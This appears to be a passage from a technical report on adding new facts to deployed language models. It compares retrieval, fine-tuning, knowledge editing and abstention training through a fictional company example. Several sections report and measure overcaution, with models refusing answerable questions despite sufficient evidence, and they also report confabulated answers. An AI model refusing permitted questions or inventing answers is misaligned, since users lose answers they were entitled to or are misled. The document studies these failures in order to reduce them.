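A retrieval system can also fail by refusing to answer when the retrieved text contains the evidence. LIT-RAGBench measures both errors with 114 questions about invented companies and products, so that a model cannot answer from its weights. For 54 questions, the context contains the evidence. Another 54 repeat those questions with the evidence removed, and the last six have contradictory or incomplete passages. The table gives results for some of the 15 models tested on the English version.

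| Model | Handled correctly when evidence was missing or faulty (%) | Refused despite sufficient evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 93.3 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.7 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.3 | 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.3 | 22.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 looks best in the first column. It correctly handled two more of the 60 questions with missing or faulty evidence than GPT-5 did, but it also refused 15 more of the 54 questions it could have answered. Llama 3.1 8B did poorly in both columns, so frequent refusals do not show that a model can judge its evidence well.

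Language also affected refusal rates. Claude Sonnet 4 refused only 14.8% of the answerable questions in the original Japanese. Splitting a long table across several chunks often caused models to abstain too, even though all the rows were there. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may balance answering and abstaining differently.

### Rewarding answers that rest on evidence

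Reinforcement learning can train a model to make both decisions. In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built training examples from real search results. They made sure that half of the examples included the supporting passage. In the other half, they replaced it with a distracting passage from the dataset and kept the other results, so that the model could not identify an unanswerable question just by noticing that the context was obviously irrelevant.

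The model must either quote its evidence or declare that the evidence is insufficient. It earns 0.5 points for following the format and another point for choosing correctly. If it correctly chooses to quote, it earns more points the closer its quotation and answer are to the reference versions. After declaring the evidence insufficient, the model may still answer from memory, but that answer earns no points.

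Zhao and colleagues compared GRACE with prompting, supervised fine-tuning and several other trained models on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles, and QASPER, which asks about research papers. The table covers GRACE, the original models and two of the rival methods, ARENA and TrustAlign, and shows the percentage of questions that a language-model judge marked as handled correctly.

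| Model and training | HotpotQA, evidence present | HotpotQA, evidence missing | QASPER, evidence present | QASPER, evidence missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, no further training | 89.5 | 60.8 | 78.8 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3 4B, ARENA | 90.5 | 38.7 | 73.5 | 20.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, TrustAlign | 11.5 | 96.6 | 36.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | 91.6 | 66.2 | 74.3 | 74.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no further training | 27.4 | 89.2 | 70.6 | 30.7 |
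| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 88.9 | 44.6 | 70.1 | 74.5 |

ARENA rewards good answers but does not account for missing evidence, and the model learned to answer even without it. With TrustAlign, by contrast, the model refused nearly everything on HotpotQA. GRACE gave Qwen the best balance between answering and abstaining, although on QASPER part of the gain in abstention came with worse results on answerable questions. On HotpotQA, Llama refused too much before GRACE, but afterward it answered over half of the questions it should have declined.

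Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, instead adjusted the rewards to the model's confidence. If $c$ is the average probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer, and $y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$2y-1-0.5\,(c-y)^2.$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores about −1.41, compared with −1.05 for one given with 30% confidence.

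The reward for abstaining depends on how often the model is right when it answers the same question. During training, the model responds to each question several times. The researchers use the right and wrong answers to calculate $q$, the probability that the model's true accuracy on that question is below 50%, and set the reward for abstaining to $0.5\,(2q-1)$. If one answer is right and five are wrong, $q$ is about 94% and abstaining earns 0.44 points, while if five are right and one is wrong, abstaining loses 0.44 points.

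Zhang and colleagues compared this with TruthRL, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Every model received five Wikipedia passages per question. The percentages below are averages over three sets of questions, calculated from the scores they report.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, TruthRL | 42.2 | 20.3 | 37.5 |
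| Llama 3 8B, CalibraRL | 36.0 | 14.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthRL | 38.3 | 22.9 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CalibraRL | 40.0 | 19.2 | 40.8 |

With Qwen, CalibraRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones. With Llama, it lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Calibration error fell by 30.8% on average across the two models, but Llama's was still 19 points on Natural Questions.

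CalibraRL rewards a correct answer wherever it comes from, so a model can get full reward by answering from memory, whereas GRACE requires the retrieved passages to support the answer. GRACE is closer to what an operator needs when the documents are newer than the model's weights, but it depends on training data in which someone has marked the supporting sentences.

### Pretraining a model without names

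A more drastic remedy is to stop the model from learning facts about named things. Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, replaced the names of people, places and organisations in the pretraining text with placeholders such as "PERSON184". A name kept the same placeholder throughout one document but not across documents, so the model could follow who did what without connecting those actions to a real person. When someone asks a question, a program replaces the names in the question and the documents in the same way, then restores the original names in the answer.

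Researchers trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their training text contained names. In the pair with 1.7 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, the ordinary model correctly answered 33.8% of closed-book questions from the LAMA dataset, and the model trained without names answered 3.7%. When the context contained the relevant information, the model trained without names did better, with 45.6% correct compared to 38.9% for the ordinary model.

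The closed-book result is weaker evidence about what the weights store than it seems, because the questions had placeholders instead of names, and no model could give the birthplace of an unidentified "PERSON1". This hardly matters for retrieval, because the system itself replaces the names, which blocks recall whether or not the weights store the facts.

In another test, models trained on 10 billion tokens could decide whether to search Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the model without names searched for 56% of the questions, compared with 41% for the ordinary model. Its rate of unsupported answers was 13.2%, compared with 21.5% for the ordinary model, and its accuracy was 44.9%, compared with 38.2%. It was also better calibrated in separate tests. It still gave some unsupported answers, so removing remembered facts did not eliminate the tendency to guess.

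Such a model could not name Owen Pell from memory. It could still pick Pell's placeholder from an old annual report, although the researchers left dates and numbers in the text, so it would have the dates to guide it. It would also have less basis for rejecting a false document about a well-known person. The largest models in the study had 3 billion parameters and needed fine-tuning for each set of questions. Applying the method to a finished model requires pretraining it again, so it is an option for developers but not for Tarnwick's operator.

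### Do citations support the answers?

One claimed advantage of retrieval is that the system can cite its sources. A citation helps only if the cited passage supports the particular answer given. This is a stricter test than sufficient context, which requires only that the passage support some answer.

The errors that Leung and colleagues found suggest how often a model could misrepresent its source material even when it has the right material. Their program classed 178 of the 832 wrong answers as misinterpretations of this kind. For example, the system had to give the sentences of two defendants. It gave one, and for the other it said only that the defendant had the right to appeal within 30 days. A link to the court's judgment would have made this answer look well supported. After the improvements to search, 164 of the 534 remaining errors were still misinterpretations.

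A correct answer can have an unsupported citation too. In the canary trials, the three commercial systems gave 45 correct answers that no document in the collection contained. Any citation to the collection for those answers would have been false, and a test that measured only accuracy would not have detected it.

Such errors can clearly cause harm in legal research, because lawyers rely on being able to check an authority. Leung and colleagues cite Magesh and colleagues' 2025 study of commercial legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?*, as part of their evidence that retrieval systems in real use still make errors.

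GRACE makes answers easier to check by having the model quote the sentences it relies on. A program can confirm that the quotation appears in the document, but someone still has to judge whether it supports the answer. The main comparison of GRACE with other methods scores the answers and refusals but not the quotations, so it does not show how often a correct answer came with the right evidence.

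### Correcting and deleting facts

Retrieval is also claimed to let an operator correct or delete a fact without retraining. Correction is simple when the documents are the model's only source. If the announcement gives the wrong date for Marrant's appointment, the operator corrects the announcement, and the next answer can use the new date. Changing a document doesn't risk damaging other facts in the weights, unlike fine-tuning and editing.

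Deletion is less reliable, because removing a document doesn't change the model's weights. In *Rethinking Agentic RAG*, the models still answered about one question in ten correctly after the researchers removed the supporting passages. The canary results also support this. If Tarnwick's operator deletes every document that names Owen Pell, the model can still produce the name from its pretraining.

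For a fact that was never in the training data, such as an internal phone number, deleting every copy from the collection should be enough. For a public fact, the operator would have to delete the documents and then ask the model about the fact to see whether it abstains.

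## Which method does best on the same new facts?

Most of the studies so far tested one kind of method on its own set of facts, so Tarnwick's operator cannot choose a method by comparing their scores. A fair comparison tests every method on the same facts with the same questions. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2023) is an early example. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that retrieval often matches or beats fine-tuning on questions about single facts.

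The best method differed across four comparisons from 2026. Fine-tuning came first in two, retrieval in another, and a combination of training and retrieval in the fourth.

### Weekly updates about cancer treatments

In *MedKIT*, Thede, Atri and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on comparisons of cancer treatments, such as the finding that the drug combination FULV is inferior to IFL for a certain use in colon cancer. They added 283 results in 48 weekly batches to five models with 4 or 8 billion parameters. The results were published from 2025 onward, so the models were unlikely to have seen them.

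The model took five tests on each fact. It answered the question used for the update by choosing "superior", "inferior" or "no difference", then answered paraphrases of that question and a version with the two treatments swapped. In the two harder tests, it compared the treatments in its own words and recommended a treatment in response to a question that named neither. GPT-4o scored the answers to these two tests, and the table converts its scores to a scale from 0 to 100.

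The table shows the change in points, averaged from the results for each of the five models. "Related facts" are about other conditions, usually in the same group of cancers, and should not change. "Earlier updates" shows how much of the gain from previous weeks remained. MEMOIR is a memory-based editor like GRACE and WISE. IKE does not change the weights and instead puts examples of past edits in the context. The LoRA row combines three versions of LoRA.

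| Method | Same question | Paraphrase | Reversed | Own words | Recommendation | Related facts | Earlier updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | +21 | +12 | −5 | −59 | −19 | −27 | −3 |
| AlphaEdit | −10 | −17 | −18 | −59 | −21 | −38 | −19 |
| GRACE | +46 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +13 |
| WISE | +14 | +7 | −1 | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| MEMOIR | +60 | +51 | +14 | −1 | −2 | +2 | +17 |
| IKE | +51 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
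| LoRA | +59 | +47 | +24 | −2 | −1 | −6 | +22 |
| Keyword search | +11 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Vector search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Correct abstract supplied | +28 | +19 | +23 | +19 | +40 | – | – |

LoRA did best overall, but it left many contradictions. Before the updates, the models were right on 35% of the original questions and 40% of the reversed ones. LoRA raised these figures to about 94% and 64%, so the models must have got at least 30% of the facts right in one direction and wrong in the other. For MEMOIR, the same calculation gives at least 41%. Even the reversed score may overstate what the models learned, because the right answer is "no difference" for 43% of the whole benchmark. That answer stays the same when the treatments are swapped, so a model that had memorised only the answer would still get those questions right.

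GRACE and IKE gained about 50 points on the original question and nothing on paraphrases. They seem to find the stored fact only when the question has the same wording as the update. MEMIT and AlphaEdit did much more harm. MEMIT reduced scores on general tests of knowledge, behaviour and instruction following by 26–39% and AlphaEdit by 53–82%, compared with 4–6% for LoRA.

Retrieval did badly partly because the search usually failed. The collection also held evidence from before 2025, much of it about similar trials. Keyword search put the right abstract among its top three results for only 40% of the original questions. Supplying the correct abstract raised accuracy by 28 points, so a search that finds it 40% of the time should add about 11, and it did. But keyword search found the right abstract for 49% of the paraphrases, and accuracy on them did not improve. The wrong abstracts may have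 misled the model.

Letting the model write and refine its own searches found more of the evidence but did not fix the problem. In the failures that Thede and colleagues inspected, the system often found a trial of the right disease but the wrong treatment or stage. Sometimes it found the right trial, but the model still got the direction of the comparison wrong.

The recommendation scores are hard to interpret. An answer that mentioned neither treatment scored a neutral 50 points, and the models averaged 47 before any update. A method could therefore show no change because the answers seldom mentioned either treatment. Supplying the abstract also gives the model the treatments to discuss, which may account for some of the 40-point gain.

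Damage to related facts depended heavily on the model. LoRA changed scores on these facts by less than 1.5 points in four of the five models, but lowered them by 21–31 points in the fifth, Bio-Medical-Llama. All three versions of LoRA also lost much of what they had learned in earlier weeks. SEEKR, the version with replay, kept the most, gaining 30 points on earlier updates compared with 51 on the current ones.

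Thede and colleagues repeated part of the comparison with two models and facts from Wikidata. MEMIT did much better there, gaining 38 points on the original questions and 23 on paraphrases. MEMOIR beat SEEKR on both kinds of question. None of the four methods tested improved answers that required combining facts.

### Facts that change more than once

If a company replaces its chief executive twice in a year, a model may need to know all three names. Liu and colleagues tested how well methods handle such changes in *RAG or Learning?*, using 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025. The table shows the percentage of exact answers from Llama 3.1 8B. ReAct is a form of retrieval that lets the model search again before answering, and Chronos is the researchers' own method.

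| Method | Facts before 2024 | One date | Several dates | Several subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| ROME | 10.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 25.2 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 46.9 | 11.1 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| ReAct retrieval | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 |
| Chronos | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

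The editing methods either damaged old answers or changed almost nothing. With LoRA, the model learned individual facts but could rarely list everyone who had held a position during a given period.

Plain retrieval appears to have damaged historical answers as badly as ROME did, but the cause is different. The prompt told the model to return only an answer and to use only the retrieved facts, all of which dated from 2024 or later. The model still had its old knowledge in its weights but was instructed not to use it, so abstaining would have been the right response to a question about 2014. The test would have marked that response wrong.

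Chronos works in five steps:

1. The model extracts the people, organisations and other subjects in the question, along with the period it asks about.
2. A search ranks each stored fact by $0.75\,s+0.25\,e^{-\Delta/180}$, where $s$ is its similarity to the subject and $\Delta$ is the number of days between the fact's date and that period.
3. The model adds relevant facts from its own memory, with dates.
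4. It adds further facts or searches for something that is missing.
5. The program arranges everything in date order, both as one timeline and as a separate history of each subject, and the model answers from these.

The ranking formula favors facts dated close to the time asked about, even if they weren't true then. Suppose a customer asks who ran Tarnwick in March 2026, and the database records that Pell took over in 2019 and Marrant on September 1, 2026. If both facts have a similarity of 0.8, Pell's appointment, which gives the right answer, scores 0.60 because it is seven years too early to get any credit for its date. Marrant's scores 0.71 because it is only 154 days too late. Chronos can still answer correctly if the search returns both facts, since the timeline would show who came first. The benchmark was unlikely to reveal this weakness because all its stored facts fall within 22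 months.

The third step explains most of the improvement on historical questions. When the researchers removed it from the version that used GPT-4o, accuracy on these questions fell from 64.0% to 6.3%. The step also encourages the model to write down events from memory, and the researchers did not measure how often the model invented them.

Chronos also had the advantage of a final prompt that let the model reason step by step, while the prompt for plain retrieval forbade any reasoning in the answer. This may account for some of its gain on questions about several dates or subjects. The timeline and histories mattered too. Removing the histories of individual subjects lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about several subjects from 71.2% to 50.9%, although there were only 59 of these questions.

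### Teaching new events and when to abstain

Zheng and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a model still answers "I don't know" after an update. Their benchmark, ParallelEvents, describes 41 fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, such as typhoons, elections and a football World Cup. Their training method, SYNAPSE, has two main stages.

In the first stage, GPT-4.1 writes 6–15 news articles about each event, and the model continues pretraining on them. GPT-4.1 also checks the articles against the facts and one another, and in one test it rewrote 31% of the paragraphs to remove inconsistencies.

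The second stage uses DPO on pairs of better and worse responses. For a question the new facts can answer, the better response reasons its way to the answer, and the worse one gives an outdated or invented answer or abstains unnecessarily. For an unanswerable question, the better response abstains and the worse one confidently invents an answer. Unanswerable questions account for 40% of the pairs about events. In Tarnwick's case, "Ilse Marrant" would be the better response in a pair with "Owen Pell", and an admission of ignorance would be the better response in a pair with an invented head of the Lisbon office.

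If $y_w$ is the better response and $y_l$ the worse one, the loss for a pair is

$$-\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability the model now gives a response, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave that response before this stage, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The loss starts at $\ln 2$, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better response and cuts the probability of the worse one to a tenth of what it was, the loss falls to 0.55. A small additional term keeps raising the probability of the better response. Finally, the model trains on general preference data from the Tulu 3 dataset to preserve its other abilities.

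The researchers tested abstention with 258 questions about events that were not in the data, or about details too specific for the model to know, such as the exact temperature during a hurricane. The table shows the results after adding 542 facts.

| Model | Abstained before training (%) | Abstained after event training only (%) | Abstained after full SYNAPSE (%) | Answerable questions correct after full SYNAPSE (%) |
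|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.0 | 69.0 | 83.3 | 73.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 77.1 | 62.8 | 65.9 | 64.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 66.7 | 72.5 | 74.8 | 79.1 |

Llama's result is better than the small change suggests. Before training, it knew none of the events in the benchmark, so it could abstain from every question about them. Afterward, it had to answer questions about one typhoon and abstain from questions about another. OLMo lost 11 points despite the abstention examples. The test questions are also the same two types as those examples, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of unanswerable questions.

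The researchers also tested parts of the method on Llama with 150 facts. Next-token training on the articles alone reduced abstention from 82.9% to 1.4%. This is direct evidence that continued pretraining can remove an assistant's tendency to abstain from questions it can't answer, even though the articles contain no questions and answers.

The order of the preference training mattered almost as much:

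| Order of event pairs and Tulu 3 | Answerable questions correct (%) | Abstained on unanswerable questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Alternating at every step | 89.5 | 2.9 |
| Events first, then Tulu 3 | 85.6 | 70.0 |
| Tulu 3 first, then events | 81.0 | 70.0 |
| Alternating every 100 steps | 77.9 | 82.9 |

An operator who looked only at accuracy would choose the model that almost never abstains. (The paper also gives the second row's abstention rate as 82.9% and doesn't explain the difference.) In a separate test, raising the share of abstention examples from 10% to 50% increased abstention by almost 53% and reduced accuracy by 6.2%.

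SYNAPSE caused some forgetting of old facts. With 542 new facts, Llama's accuracy on PopQA, a general-knowledge test, fell from 33.0% to 31.1%. A more sensitive test used 151 historical facts that the model had previously answered correctly and with confidence. The model's confidence in the right answer fell for 69% of them after SYNAPSE, compared with 95% after ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

Most of these facts concern new events, whereas Tarnwick's operator has to replace an old answer. In a smaller experiment, Zheng and colleagues replaced 100 existing facts in Llama with false ones. When they trained only on the replacements, accuracy on questions whose answers should not have changed was 10.0%. Adding similar questions with unchanged answers to the training data raised it to 52.1%, close to the 54.1% of a model trained on neither, and also helped the model learn the replacements.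 The operator could likewise add questions about chief executives who have kept their jobs.

Models edited with ROME, MEMIT, WISE and AlphaEdit learned few of the new facts and almost stopped abstaining. After 542 facts, they answered between 1.5% and 9.2% of the answerable questions correctly and abstained on only 4.9% of the unanswerable ones. Their answers were often incoherent, so the low abstention rate partly reflects damage to the models.

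### Adding retrieval to a trained model

Retrieval methods that follow links between facts in a graph had the opposite fault, which was abstaining too often. They account for the 72.5% abstention rate mentioned at the start, and Llama got only 17.1% of the answerable questions right with them. Some of these abstentions were reasonable because the methods often failed to give the model the relevant facts.

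IKE worked much better. Zheng and colleagues compared it with SYNAPSE and with a combination in which the trained model also received ten retrieved facts. These are Llama's results after 542 facts, as percentages correct.

| Method | All questions | Single fact | Several linked facts | Consequences of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IKE, 32 retrieved facts | 64.2 | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| SYNAPSE | 73.7 | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
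| SYNAPSE and 10 retrieved facts | 79.8 | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

The combination helped most with exact details. Nearly two-thirds of the questions that IKE answered better than SYNAPSE involved numbers, such as a typhoon's wind speed, and retrieval supplied these. But the combination lowered accuracy on questions about consequences by more than 7 points.

SYNAPSE's lead over IKE on consequences may not come entirely from knowledge of the events. A model can often guess that insurance premiums will rise after a hurricane, if it doesn't abstain. With the methods that only put facts in the context, the model abstained on 44% of these questions, while SYNAPSE trained the model on many questions of this type.

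### Multiple-choice questions about 2024

Yang and colleagues compared fine-tuning and retrieval on over 10,000 questions that require combining facts about events in 2024. Each question had four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No update (%) | Continued pretraining (%) | Retrieval (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 27.6 | 32.0 | 65.4 | 81.3 |
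| Llama 2 7B | 27.8 | 32.9 | 67.2 | 83.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, instruction-tuned | 32.6 | 39.2 | 75.3 | 88.4 |

The test's design gave supervised fine-tuning a large advantage. Two language models wrote questions about the same short passages. One model's questions were used for training and the other's for testing, so a test question could closely resemble a training question. The fine-tuned models also learned to choose among options, which helps even if they learn no new facts. On QASC, a set of science questions that do not depend on recent events, supervised fine-tuning produced a similar improvement, from 34–46% to 78–87%.

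The weak result for continued pretraining comes from training on the original articles, without rewriting them in many forms. This agrees with earlier evidence that a model learns little from training repeatedly on the same document, but it does not show how a method like EntiGraph would have done. None of the models could abstain, because the test always took the highest-scoring option as the answer.

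### Why the rankings differ

How well retrieval works depends heavily on the quality of the search. When Liu and colleagues searched a clean list of 513 short facts, plain retrieval answered most simple questions. In the medical collection, which contained many similar trials, the search usually missed the right one. Tarnwick's announcement might be easy to find in a small company archive but hard to find among thousands of press releases about executives.

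The ranking of methods also depends on the type of question. GRACE looks excellent when the test repeats the question used for the update, but useless when the test paraphrases it. In *RAG or Learning?*, LoRA scored 71% on simple questions drawn directly from the trained facts. On ParallelEvents, where many questions required combining facts or working out consequences, LoRA and a method that trains a single layer averaged 12%.

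Adding more facts made every method less accurate on ParallelEvents, but by different amounts. SYNAPSE fell from 85.6% with 150 facts to 73.7% with 542 and 72.5% with 1,536. Retrieval can avoid some of this loss by putting only the relevant facts in the context. With IKE, Llama's accuracy on consequences fell from 41% to 29% when it was given all 542 facts instead of 32.

Retrieval probably works better with larger models, although the evidence is limited. Claude Opus 4.1 made better use of the correct medical abstracts than Llama 3.1 8B did, and plain retrieval with GPT-4o beat the same method with Llama on every kind of question about recent facts. The researchers changed the weights only of models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the comparisons do not show whether training improves with size in the same way.

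The results also depend on the limits placed on a method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared editing with fine-tuning in models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. When both methods had to leave unrelated knowledge about equally intact, a version of MEMIT carried new facts over to paraphrases much better than fine-tuning did, which is the reverse of the medical result for MEMIT and LoRA.

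Finally, most of these scores treat an abstention as an error. On ParallelEvents, the graph-based methods were right 17.1% of the time and abstained 72.5% of the time, so they were wrong on about 10.4% of answerable questions. SYNAPSE was right on 73.7%, and therefore wrong on at most 26.3%. If each wrong answer loses $p$ points, the two scores are equal when

$$73.7-26.3\,p=17.1-10.4\,p,$$

which gives a penalty of about 3.6. An operator who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 78% certain would apply roughly this penalty. Above it, the method that abstains too often could be the better choice, depending on how many of SYNAPSE's remaining responses were abstentions.

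### What the comparisons tested

The table shows how each method does on the four honesty failures, using only these comparisons on shared facts. "Untested" means none of the comparisons includes a usable measurement. The contradiction figures are minimums, calculated from the medical questions and their reversed versions.

| Method | Forgetting old facts | Inventing answers to unknown questions | Contradictory answers | Overconfidence |
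|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | Untested | Abstention fell from 82.9% to 1.4% | Untested | Untested |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Historical accuracy fell from 46.0% to 35.1% | Untested | At least 30% of facts | Untested |
| Weight editing | Historical accuracy fell to 10.8% with ROME and 25.2% with MEMIT | Abstained on 4.9% (with WISE included) | At least 21% of facts with MEMIT | Untested |
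| Memory-based editing | Little change | Tested only for WISE, in the figure above | At least 40% of facts with GRACE and 41% with MEMOIR | Untested |
| Plain retrieval | Weights unchanged, but historical accuracy fell to 10.8% under a restrictive prompt | Untested | At least 6% of facts with keyword search | Untested |
| Chronos | Historical accuracy rose to 50.5% | Untested | Untested | Untested |
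| SYNAPSE | Small fall in accuracy; lower confidence in 69% of known facts | Abstained on 66–83% | Untested | Untested |
| SYNAPSE with retrieval | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Other studies have measured calibration after fine-tuning or with retrieval, but none has compared the calibration of different methods on the same new facts. SYNAPSE with retrieval is the most accurate method on ParallelEvents, but it has no results for any of the four failures. The retrieved facts could help the model detect that an answer is missing, or a passage about Tarnwick's management could lead it to name someone for the Lisbon office.

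## How should a deployed model be updated and tested?

None of these comparisons measured all four failures for any method, so Tarnwick's operator has to test the updated model before customers use it. Some of the methods studied may also be unavailable to the operator. Continued pretraining and knowledge editing require access to the weights, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not give, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service.

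### What OpenAI and Anthropic recommend

OpenAI has mostly discouraged developers from using fine-tuning to add facts. Willison (2023) quotes Ted Sanders of OpenAI, who called fine-tuning "less reliable for factual recall" and compared putting the information in the message to taking an exam with open notes. But when promoting its fine-tuning service, OpenAI said that training could "augment a model's existing knowledge".

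OpenAI's current guide, *Model optimization*, tells developers to put private or up-to-the-minute information in the prompt. It recommends supervised fine-tuning for classification, nuanced translation, producing a specific format and correcting failures to follow instructions. It does not list adding facts, although it mentions training on proprietary data to avoid repeating that data in every request. *When to fine-tune and when not to*, an opinion piece by a practitioner, also calls retrieval much simpler for knowledge outside the training data.

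OpenAI is ending its fine-tuning service. According to its published timetable, organisations that had never used the service lost access on May 7, 2026, and remaining customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. A fine-tuned model also stops working when OpenAI shuts down its base model. GPT-4.1, one of the last models open to supervised fine-tuning, shuts down on January 14, 2027, so a version trained just before the deadline would work for little more than a week.

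Anthropic uses web search to give its models information from after their knowledge cutoff. According to Anthropic, the cutoff of its current models appears to be June 2026, before Marrant's appointment. Anthropic's *Web search tool* explains that Claude decides when to search. It searches for current or changing information, including details of people and organisations, and directly answers requests involving established facts or creative writing. An operator can use standing instructions to make Claude search more or less readily, and can limit the search to chosen websites.

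Under these rules, the question "Who runs Tarnwick Instruments?" should trigger a search. A request to draft a letter to Tarnwick's chief executive might not, because it looks like a writing task, and the model could then address the letter to Owen Pell. The operator should test both prompts and record whether the model searched. Failed searches are easy to miss because the service still returns a success code and reports the error inside the response.

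Anthropic charges $10 per 1,000 searches. A question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, which cost 1–3 cents, plus the cost of the text they return. In Anthropic's example, a question about Claude Shannon's birth date used 6,039 input tokens, which would cost about 6 cents at the price Anthropic lists for Claude Fable 5.

### Wrong answers and abstentions in current models

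The AA-Omniscience benchmark measures how often leading models answer wrongly when they have no documents or search tools. The original version had 6,000 questions. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, which omits questions that had become too easy and has 3,000 in total, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Both versions deduct a point for a wrong answer and nothing for an abstention.

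The results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, also gives a hallucination rate, defined as

$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not get right, so it can look alarmingly high for a model that makes few mistakes overall. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score, 67, and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It did not get 21% of the questions right, so its hallucination rate is about $12/21$, or 57%.

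Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, about 4%, so it gave wrong answers to at most 4% of all the questions. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. It probably declines to answer most of the questions, which keeps its rate low but would make it of little use to Tarnwick's customers.

Developers' own figures can be hard to compare with these. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) reports that OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% within hours. OpenAI also lowered the figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. It described the changes to its launch post as fixes to give the best estimate of performance. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a rate of 51% for Astra on the earlier version of AA-Omniscience.

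Neither figure predicts how often Astra would invent something about Tarnwick. To estimate that, the operator needs its own fixed set of questions and must test the whole system with them, including its instructions, documents and search tool.

### Choosing a method

The right method depends mainly on how the facts will change and what customers will do with them. In the table, "tested" means that an experiment compared the method with others in similar circumstances, and "inferred" means that the recommendation follows from other findings.

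| Circumstance | Recommended method | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Facts change every week or month | Retrieval from dated documents | Tested on 513 dated facts, but it works only if the search finds the right document |
| A few facts matter in most conversations | State them in the standing instructions | Inferred |
| Many stable facts must support reasoning | Train on varied documents and on questions that call for abstention | Tested on invented events, in models with up to 8 billion parameters |
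| Customers need exact figures from those facts | Add retrieval to the trained model | Tested for accuracy only |
| Answers must show their sources | Retrieval with quotations that a program can check | Inferred |
| The operator may have to delete facts | Keep the facts in documents and out of the weights | Inferred |
| The model works offline | Search a copy of the documents on the same machine, and train only if that is impractical | Inferred |
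| One detail was always wrong and little depends on it | A single edit, as a temporary correction | Small side effects tested; temporary use inferred |

More than one row may apply. If facts change often and must support reasoning, the operator should probably start with retrieval and let the model reason before it answers, because a document is much easier to replace than a trained fact. The operator should not train the model on facts that will need to be deleted, even where training would give better answers.

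How to supply the facts also depends on how many there are. A dozen fit in the model's instructions, but a few hundred need a search. With many thousands of similar documents, the search may become the main source of error, as it did in the medical comparison.

The best way to add Marrant's appointment is to put a dated announcement in the document collection, since customers may also ask who ran the company earlier. If the model is Tarnwick's own customer assistant, the operator could add a line to the standing instructions: "Ilse Marrant has been chief executive since September 1, 2026. Owen Pell held the post before that." The model would then have the fact even when it does not search.

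### Five sets of questions

The operator should write the test before updating the model and run it on both the old and new versions. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* gives similar advice and suggests holding back some training examples as a control. This works for a style or format, but it works differently for facts because the model never learns the ones held back. The model should usually abstain when asked about them, so these examples belong with the unanswerable questions.

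Each of the five sets below is aimed at a different failure.

| Set | Example | Failure it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | Who runs Tarnwick Instruments? Which company does Ilse Marrant run? | The model has not learned the fact, or knows it in only one direction |
| Consequences | Draft a letter to Tarnwick's chief executive. Is Owen Pell still in charge? | Contradictory answers |
| Old facts near the new ones | Who ran Tarnwick in 2025? Who runs Brackmoor Tools? | The new fact has leaked or overwritten the past |
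| Unrelated old facts | Who founded Science of Mind? | Factual forgetting |
| Unanswerable neighbours | Who runs Tarnwick's Lisbon office? | Confabulation |

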